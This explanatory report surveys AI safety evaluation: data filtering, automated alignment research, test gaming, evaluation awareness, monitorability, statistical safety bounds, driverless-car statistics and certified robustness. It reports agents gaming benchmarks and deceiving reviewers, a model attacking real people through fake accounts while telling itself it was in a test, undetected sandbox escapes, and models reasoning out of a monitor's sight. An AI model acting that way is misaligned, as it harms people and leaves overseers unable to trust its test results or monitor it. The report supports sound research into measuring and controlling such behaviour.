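O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Ordinary safety training offers little protection there, because a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo it. Their filter had two stages:

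1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of words associated with hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
2. A small language model read the rest and decided which to remove.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

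The team tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original benchmark by always choosing the longest of four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could guess without reading them. It also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and the team saw no loss in their general knowledge.

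The team tested whether the filtered models would stay ignorant by training them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning substantially, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. One of those added protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

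Slow relearning is better evidence than a refusal that a model lacks the knowledge, because a model that has only learned to hide its knowledge tends to recover it after a little retraining. But slow relearning only shows that restoring the knowledge takes effort, and doesn't permanently prevent it. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, so a determined group could go much further.

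The filtered models still answered the questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Filtering also requires the subject to be concentrated in recognisable documents. Keywords can identify virology papers, but deception appears throughout novels, history and the news.

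### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

AI agents can now do some of this training research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce one failure at a time in open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), unsupported claims and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, an agent would propose a training method, run it for about half an hour on one processor, receive a score and try again.

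The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. One benchmark with no improvement makes this mean zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one symptom and ignoring the others.

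For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to longer conversations with an automated auditor called Petri, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods also outscored the fixes that 28 experienced human researchers had proposed for seven of the failures. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their fixes after seeing results, and each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

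The agents needed benchmarks to optimise against, so they could not address failures that nobody has noticed yet or that are too rare to show up in a few hundred test questions. Half-hour experiments would also miss any failures that emerge only when a model works on its own for days. The team did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their result supports the claim that ten known behaviours became less common in small models on tests of those behaviours. The method has least to offer a developer worried about deliberate concealment, because that behaviour is hard to measure.

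### When the test becomes the target

A measure loses value as independent evidence once someone trains against it. Suppose safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favor of safety. But suppose the developer keeps producing new versions, up to ten, until one passes. If every version is unsafe and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If every version is safe, at least one will almost certainly pass, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1. This can happen even if no model cheats and the developer acts in good faith.

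The agents in the ten-failure experiment did this on their own. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. Only one of the 39 came near the top of its leaderboard. Even without cheating, improvements did not generalise when agents trained against a single benchmark instead of several.

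The usual reply is to hold a test back, which works only as long as nobody uses the results to choose between models. The experiment shows how quickly that can happen. For the larger models and the Petri audits, the team picked whichever of the leading methods scored best on the held-out benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark part of the selection and left Petri as the real test.

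In a further run, however, Claude Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly. It spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised that model's score to 65% with only about 2,400 examples, close to the released model's 72%. Because of this optimisation, the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the same score would be from a model whose trainers had never used Petri.

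### Models that recognise the test

Holding a test back does not help if the model can tell that it is a test. Recent figures for Anthropic's Claude models show this difficulty. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But when UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure also appears in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

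The two percentages come from different tests. Even if they came from the same one, they would be compatible with very different violation rates in the 4% of scenarios where the model suspected nothing. The rate there would be about 78% (3.1 ÷ 4) if the model committed violations only in those scenarios, and 3.1% if suspicion made no difference.

A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on it by inspecting the model's internal states during the company's own audits. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company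 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers would need that estimate to correct the 3.1% figure.

It is also uncertain whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack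 would harm real people, so its belief that it was in a test seems to have served as an excuse for harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A model that misbehaves in a test has still shown that it can choose to do so. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it thought it was being evaluated. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation.

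### Tests closer to real use

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also finds its newer models often detect tests, and advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. In the run on Opus 4.8, Chen's team rejected any training method that increased evaluation awareness. Models keep getting better at spotting flaws, however, so it also helps to measure how awareness affects behaviour, as the OpenAI and Apollo study did by comparing behaviour with and without it.

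Tests also have to take place when the risk is present. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version before release could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. A model may already be doing work inside the company before that final version is tested.

Monitoring a model during real work avoids the artificial setting. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. For example, models can now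 solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor no reasoning to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

UK AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. These runs used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and measure what the model can do when asked, not how often it would try unprompted. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

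### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's words and actions have become less informative, researchers may be able to learn more from its internal activity. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, and look for patterns that correspond to a plan, a belief or a suspicion. Anthropic's figure of 43% relies on this kind of evidence because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

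Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

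Measuring their reliability is difficult because few models are known to be dangerous. A motive that researchers plant, as in the experiment with the invented quirks, may leave different traces from one that arises by accident. Developers also have to avoid using the monitor as a training signal, because a model that learns not to trigger it might have lost the motive or might only have learned to represent it in a form the monitor does not detect.

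## Statistical bounds from testing

Most of the tests described so far produced a rate, such as covert actions in 0.4% of cases, that describes only the cases tested. Testers can use statistics to calculate a bound on the rate across all the cases they might have drawn. This bound is easiest to calculate when the tests find nothing wrong.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, whatever it did before. The chance that n answers in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a run would be very unlikely, so a tester who sees one can rule out large values of p. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would give the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the 95% upper confidence bound:

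(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

After 10,000 harmless answers, the rate of harmful ones could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a service that answers 100 million queries a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, testers would need 300 million harmless answers, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

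The 95% means that a tester who uses this method repeatedly will state a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's true rate is below its bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

When some tests fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. The bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures.

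| Harmful answers in 10,000 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 in 10,000 |

Many papers instead report a two-sided interval, with both a lower and an upper limit. The 5% chance of error is then split between the two limits, which raises the upper limit after a test with no failures to about 3.7/n.

### What the bound takes for granted

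The formula assumes independent trials. If testers write 100 versions of each of 100 questions, they get 10,000 answers, but the model may treat all the versions of a question alike. In the worst case they have only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

The bound also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Attackers break this assumption because they look for inputs that make the model fail. The assumption also fails if the model recognises the test, because its behaviour in the test is then not a sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

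The bound on harm depends on how accurately a person or classifier identifies harmful answers. If a classifier catches a share s of harmful answers and raises no alarm in 10,000 answers, the bound on the rate of harm is about 3/(10,000 × s). A classifier that misses half of the harmful answers therefore doubles the bound to 6 in 10,000. If s is unknown, the test bounds the rate of alarms but not the rate of harm.

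Finally, a clean test record continues to apply only if the model stays the same. Developers update language models often, and using one version's record as evidence about the next requires a reason to think that the update did not make failures more likely.

### How many miles driverless cars need

The fatality rate of human drivers is a natural target for driverless cars. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal outcomes per 100 million miles since 2014, and the rate has not improved. If the target is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

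*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, made this kind of calculation well known. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google's cars had covered only about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was better than people if its true death rate was 20% lower. It would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

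The second figure is so much larger because a slightly safer fleet will probably not complete 250 million miles without a death.

| Fleet's death rate compared with people | Deaths expected in 250 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.0 | 5% |
| 20% lower | 2.4 | 9% |
| 50% lower | 1.5 | 22% |
| 90% lower | 0.3 | 74% |

A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would fail this test about nine times in ten. Supporting the same conclusion would require 395 million miles in total after one death and 525 million after two.

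A commercial fleet can now drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in a practical amount of time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million through December 2025, so the fleet covered roughly 100 million miles in half a year. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

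Passing 250 million miles is not enough to establish whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate comparison of deaths and explains that it has not yet driven enough where it operates to detect a statistically significant difference. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a taxi on city streets, because it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles.

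Injuries are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

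The first row means that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to 8.8, still far below 58. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, so the count could rise, but only a large increase would change the conclusion.

The company reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in each of three cities. The 3/n rule leads to a different reading of that figure in each city.

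| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's clean record in Los Angeles is good evidence that its cars are in serious crashes less often than human-driven cars, but its clean record in Atlanta is compatible with a serious crash rate higher than that of human-driven cars.

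Waymo researchers published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and that the 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's summary of the 2025 results gives a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show a smaller reduction, 48%, in injuries from rear-end crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

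All of this evidence comes from particular roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The benchmark adjusts for where in each city the taxis drive, but not for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow.

A low average can also hide specific faults. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June 2026 recall after Waymo's cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The Machine Record (2026), an online registry, reports that the cars also passed school buses stopped with their lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin. The company had corrected its software by 17 November 2025, but the American road-safety regulator found that most of the incidents reported to it happened after that date, and it opened an inquiry in November 2026. Waymo's recall filing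 listed no collisions. Crash statistics would hardly reflect the school bus fault until a car hit a child.

The 271 million miles also combine driving from every software release. The company argues, correctly, that splitting them by release would leave too few miles in each part, but the software now on the road drove only some of the total.

### What earlier evidence can add

Before a road test, engineers have already run simulations and tested the car's parts, and an earlier version may have a long record. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, requires only one or two statements from the assessor. It then uses whichever complete prior fits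 those statements and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. The target is a higher rate, p. The most pessimistic prior puts all of the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean trials, the odds that the system meets the target are at least

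θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]^n

The second factor is the likelihood ratio of a clean run. Let p be 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. The table shows the death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that the target is met.

| Belief before testing that the car is ten times safer than people | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

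A strong prior belief reduces the required driving by almost three quarters, and someone already 95% sure needs no driving at all. The method reduces testing only to the extent that the assessor can justify the belief by other means. A prior belief of 50% gives no reduction compared with the 3/n rule, though the 95% here, unlike the one in that rule, is a degree of belief about one particular fleet.

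In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to show how little testing can do for systems that must almost never fail, such as the flight controls of an airliner. Suppose an assessor has no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all rates as equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after t hours without a failure, the assessor's belief about λ has density t·e^(−λt). The chance that the system then survives another t hours is

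∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

After t years without failure, the chance of another m years without failure is t/(t + m). After one year without failure, the chance is therefore 50% for another year and about 0.1% for another thousand years.

A common target for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand copies running continuously for about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini found that other available evidence, such as good development practice and the record of similar products, could not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and the target. An assessor who is confident in such a rate after feasible testing must have been nearly as confident before it.

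### A proved lower bound for one prompt

Language models allow a method that has no counterpart in driving, because testers with access to a model can read the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to examine one prompt at a time. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers would give the exact chance of harm, but the tree is too large to search completely. The sum for the harmful answers found so far is still a lower bound, because any others can only increase it. If a search finds two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001, the chance of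 harm is at least 0.0005.

The search looks for harmful answers as follows:

1. From 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, it computes a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two groups.
2. It scores each unfinished answer by how far the model's activity points in the harmful direction and by how probable the answer is.
3. It extends the answer with the best score by the model's most likely next tokens.
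4. When a classifier flags an unfinished answer as harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and leaves that branch.

The internal direction is a guess about where to look. If the guess is poor, the search finds less, but the total is still a valid lower bound, and more searching can only raise it.

Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced fewer than a hundred answers, none of them harmful, which gave a two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of a harmful answer. With the same budget and settings, the tree search proved that this probability is at least about 6 in 10 million. At that rate, harmful answers are far too rare to find by sampling, but if people sent the prompt 100 million times, we would expect at least about 60.

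A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar prompt, some of the proved bounds were below 10^-30. A bound that low is consistent with a model that almost never answers harmfully, but also with one that does so a tenth of the time in ways the search missed. To prove an upper bound, a search would have to count all the unexplored branches as harmful, and they usually hold nearly all of the probability.

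The meaning of the bound also depends on the classifier. In three of the four reported experiments, the classifier was a list of three words or phrases. It flagged one answer to a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi that warned this was illegal and then named a common networking tool. In these experiments, the bound is rigorous for the probability that the model writes a listed word or phrase, which can differ from the probability that it does harm. The method also requires that an answer, once classified as harmful, stays so whatever text follows, even if the next sentence is a refusal.

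### Certificates over a described set of prompts

Users send many different prompts, so testers usually want a bound for a population of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such populations. A tester lists the elements of a situation, such as a car, a barrier and heavy rain, and says how to combine them at random. The program draws independent prompts from this description, a judge marks the model's answer to each one, and the marks give a Clopper-Pearson interval. This meets the requirement that test inputs come from a stated distribution, because the tester has written the distribution down.

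In one set of experiments, the program made images of simulated driving scenes and asked two image-reading models a question about each one. Every interval has 95% confidence, and the stated sample is 200 scenes.

| Question | Model | Right answers, clear weather | Right answers, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
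| Must the car stop here? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Must the car stop here? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |

(For the top-left cell, Chaudhary and colleagues give a score of 83.2%, which 200 yes-or-no answers cannot produce, so one of the two figures is slightly wrong.)

They describe the fall to 3–10% as a critical safety risk. But the right answer to that question was always yes, and in the example they show, the model erred on the side of caution, advising against turning because visibility was poor. Llava's result on stopping in clear weather is more worrying. The right answer there was sometimes yes and sometimes no, and in the example they show, the model told the car to carry on towards a barrier.

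The intervals are valid only for the described scenes. Real roads contain things the description leaves out, and a certificate with 95% confidence does not correct for a bad description. Chaudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on the accuracy of the judge, which they treat as a separate problem.

A further experiment combined the two approaches. The team began requests for private email addresses with random jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to defeat a model's safety training. For each of 50 prompts, another tool computed proven lower and upper limits on the probability that the model would keep the address private. The program then averaged these limits and added a margin because the prompts were only a sample. Over ten tests, the intervals for Qwen-3 (4B) averaged 52% to 76%, so the model leaked an address between 24% and 48% of the time. When the team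 instead took a single answer to each prompt, the intervals averaged 94% to 99%. The team explains that the single answers reflect only the default way of choosing words, while the limits cover all the answers the model could give. A certificate must therefore state the sampling settings along with the prompts.

### Filters with a calibrated threshold

A developer can also use statistics to choose a setting that keeps the risk below a limit. Conformal risk control does this with a calibration set, a sample of prompts that the developer sets aside for the purpose. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies it to a filter that runs while a language model is writing. A second model, the guardrail, scores the text at the end of each claim (roughly a sentence). The system deletes and rewrites the claim unless the score for "safe" exceeds the score for the worst unsafe category by more than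 a set threshold. A higher threshold makes the filter stricter.

To calibrate the filter, the developer runs it on N prompts and records the average risk, a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The upper bound b on the true average is the value above a that solves

N × [a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))] = ln(1/δ)

where δ is the tolerated chance of error. The method also computes a second bound from the binomial distribution and uses the smaller of the two. If the average risk is zero, the equation gives the 3/n rule again. If it is 6% on 500 prompts and δ is 5%, the bound is about 9%, so the developer could certify this threshold for a limit of 10%. With only 100 prompts the bound would be about 13%, and the same threshold would fail.

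A developer who tries many thresholds might find one that passes by luck, just as a developer who keeps retesting new versions of a model eventually gets a pass. To guard against this, the method divides δ among the thresholds so that the total chance of certifying a bad one stays below δ. Kang and colleagues set the risk limit at 10%, and every setting they certified stayed below it on two sets of harmful requests with added attack text. Stricter thresholds gave lower risk.

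The theorem's proof limits the average risk across answers, although its wording suggests a limit for each answer. An average risk of 10% allows one answer in ten to be certainly harmful. The guardrail also supplies the risk estimate, so a harmful answer that it mistakes for a safe one passes the filter and lowers the measured risk. The experiments cannot reveal these mistakes because guardrail models, not people, score the answers.

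Conformal methods also assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and later prompts could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. This assumption fails when the mix of prompts changes. If the prompts that get harmful answers become five times as common after release, a risk of 10% becomes 50%, though the certificate still gives a limit near 10%. The attack text in the experiments came from one known method, so calibrating on it provides little evidence about new attacks. A developer can recalibrate on recent prompts, but only after users have encountered the new ones.

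### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Because clean samples give such weak bounds, researchers have also tried to estimate very small probabilities directly. Nazeri and colleagues survey several methods for doing this and point out that none is guaranteed to be accurate.

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues (2026) draw answers from unsafe versions of a model. If an unsafe version gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. A rate of one in a million then becomes one in a thousand, so 10,000 samples would contain about ten occurrences, enough for a rough estimate. But if the original model sometimes causes harm in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low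 without any sign of the error. Zhao and colleagues (2024) steer the sampling with a trained predictor of harm, an approach with a similar weakness.

Other researchers extrapolate from small tests to large-scale use. For example, Jones and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each of a modest number of prompts is to produce a bad answer, track how the highest probabilities grow as the sample grows, and project that trend to the far larger number of prompts that users will send. The projection is right only if the trend continues, and a new kind of attack could change the trend.

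A tester can estimate an agent's chance of completing a long task by splitting the task into steps. If each of three steps has a 1% chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three, but a few thousand runs started at different steps are enough to estimate each step's chance. Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested this method on tasks whose true success rates they could measure. They found that it often underestimated those rates, partly because agents can finish a task by a route that skips the listed steps. If the task is something an agent should never be able to do, an underestimate makes the agent look safer than it is.

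## Certificates of robustness and the training behind them

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, alters a network's output. Unlike a bound from testing, it also holds when an attacker chooses the change. For images, the stated size is often the most that any colour value can change. These values run from 0 to 255, so a certificate of size 8/255 covers every way of shifting each value by up to 8 steps.

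An attack that fails to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of a handwritten eight. A standard attack took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still recognised the digit. An exhaustive search then found a change of the permitted size that made the network read it as a two.

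### Interval bound propagation

One way to obtain a certificate is to replace each neuron's inputs and output with ranges. For example, a neuron might have weights 1 and −2, with its first input in [0.9, 1.1] and its second in [−0.1, 0.1]. At the centres of these ranges, the output is 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. Each input can differ from its centre by up to 0.1, so the output can differ from 1 by at most |1| × 0.1 + |−2| × 0.1 = 0.3 and must lie in [0.7, 1.3].

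Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves this range unchanged. The next layer takes the new ranges as its inputs, and so on up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

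The ranges become too wide in deep networks because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose each layer has two neurons, which compute x + y and x − y from their inputs x and y. Two such layers double each input, since (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x and (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. But interval propagation treats x + y and x − y as if both could reach their extremes at once, so it doubles the width at every layer. After ten layers, the true ranges are 32 times as wide as at the start, and the computed ones are 1,024 times as wide. The computed ranges are still valid, but may be too wide to certify anything. ReLUs add to the problem because, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, a ReLU whose input range includes zero may be on or off, and the verifier has to allow for both.

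More precise verifiers split the problem into cases, such as one with a given ReLU on and one with it off, and bound each case separately. With enough time they can settle every question, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU they split.

### Training for narrow bounds

Certified training makes networks for which even crude bounds are narrow. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues compute the worst-case scores, with the right class at its lowest and every other class at its highest. Training then minimises

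κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

Training starts with κ = 1 and no permitted change, then gradually reduces κ and enlarges the permitted change. The second term falls only if the network's ranges stay narrow where they matter, which restricts the weights the network can use.

This restriction reduces accuracy. Conventional networks correctly classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A recent network with certified training for changes of 8/255 correctly classifies 57.2% and has certificates for 35.5%. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% at this size in 2018, so the certified share has risen by about three and a half percentage points in eight years.

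Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled. When they tuned four methods with equal care, the 2018 method was still among the best at 8/255 for users who put ordinary accuracy first. They point out that tuning settings on the test images is common. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Individual certificates are still valid proofs, but fewer new images would receive one than published figures suggest.

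### Networks that cannot stretch distances

A different kind of certificate bounds how much a network's outputs can differ for two similar inputs. If an input change of length d can reduce the right class's lead by at most K × d, then a lead of m is safe against any change shorter than m/K. Length here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Multiplying the layers' bounds together gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is usually much too high.

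Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate their inputs without stretching them. Each layer's limit is then 1, and so is the product of the limits. Under this measure, multiplying the limits also gives an exact result for the add-and-subtract layers above, because each layer stretches every distance by exactly √2 and ten layers stretch it by exactly 32. The design allowed Hu and colleagues to train certifiable networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million.

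### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify large networks without analysing their layers:

1. Add Gaussian noise (random changes that follow a bell curve) with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image.
2. Classify every copy and return the most common class.
3. Estimate pA, the probability of that class, and pB, the probability of the runner-up.
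4. Certify that the most common class stays the same for any change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

To see why, suppose a flat boundary separates two classes. If 10% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. If the image moves towards the boundary by less than that, most copies stay on the correct side. Cohen and colleagues prove that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius is valid for any network.

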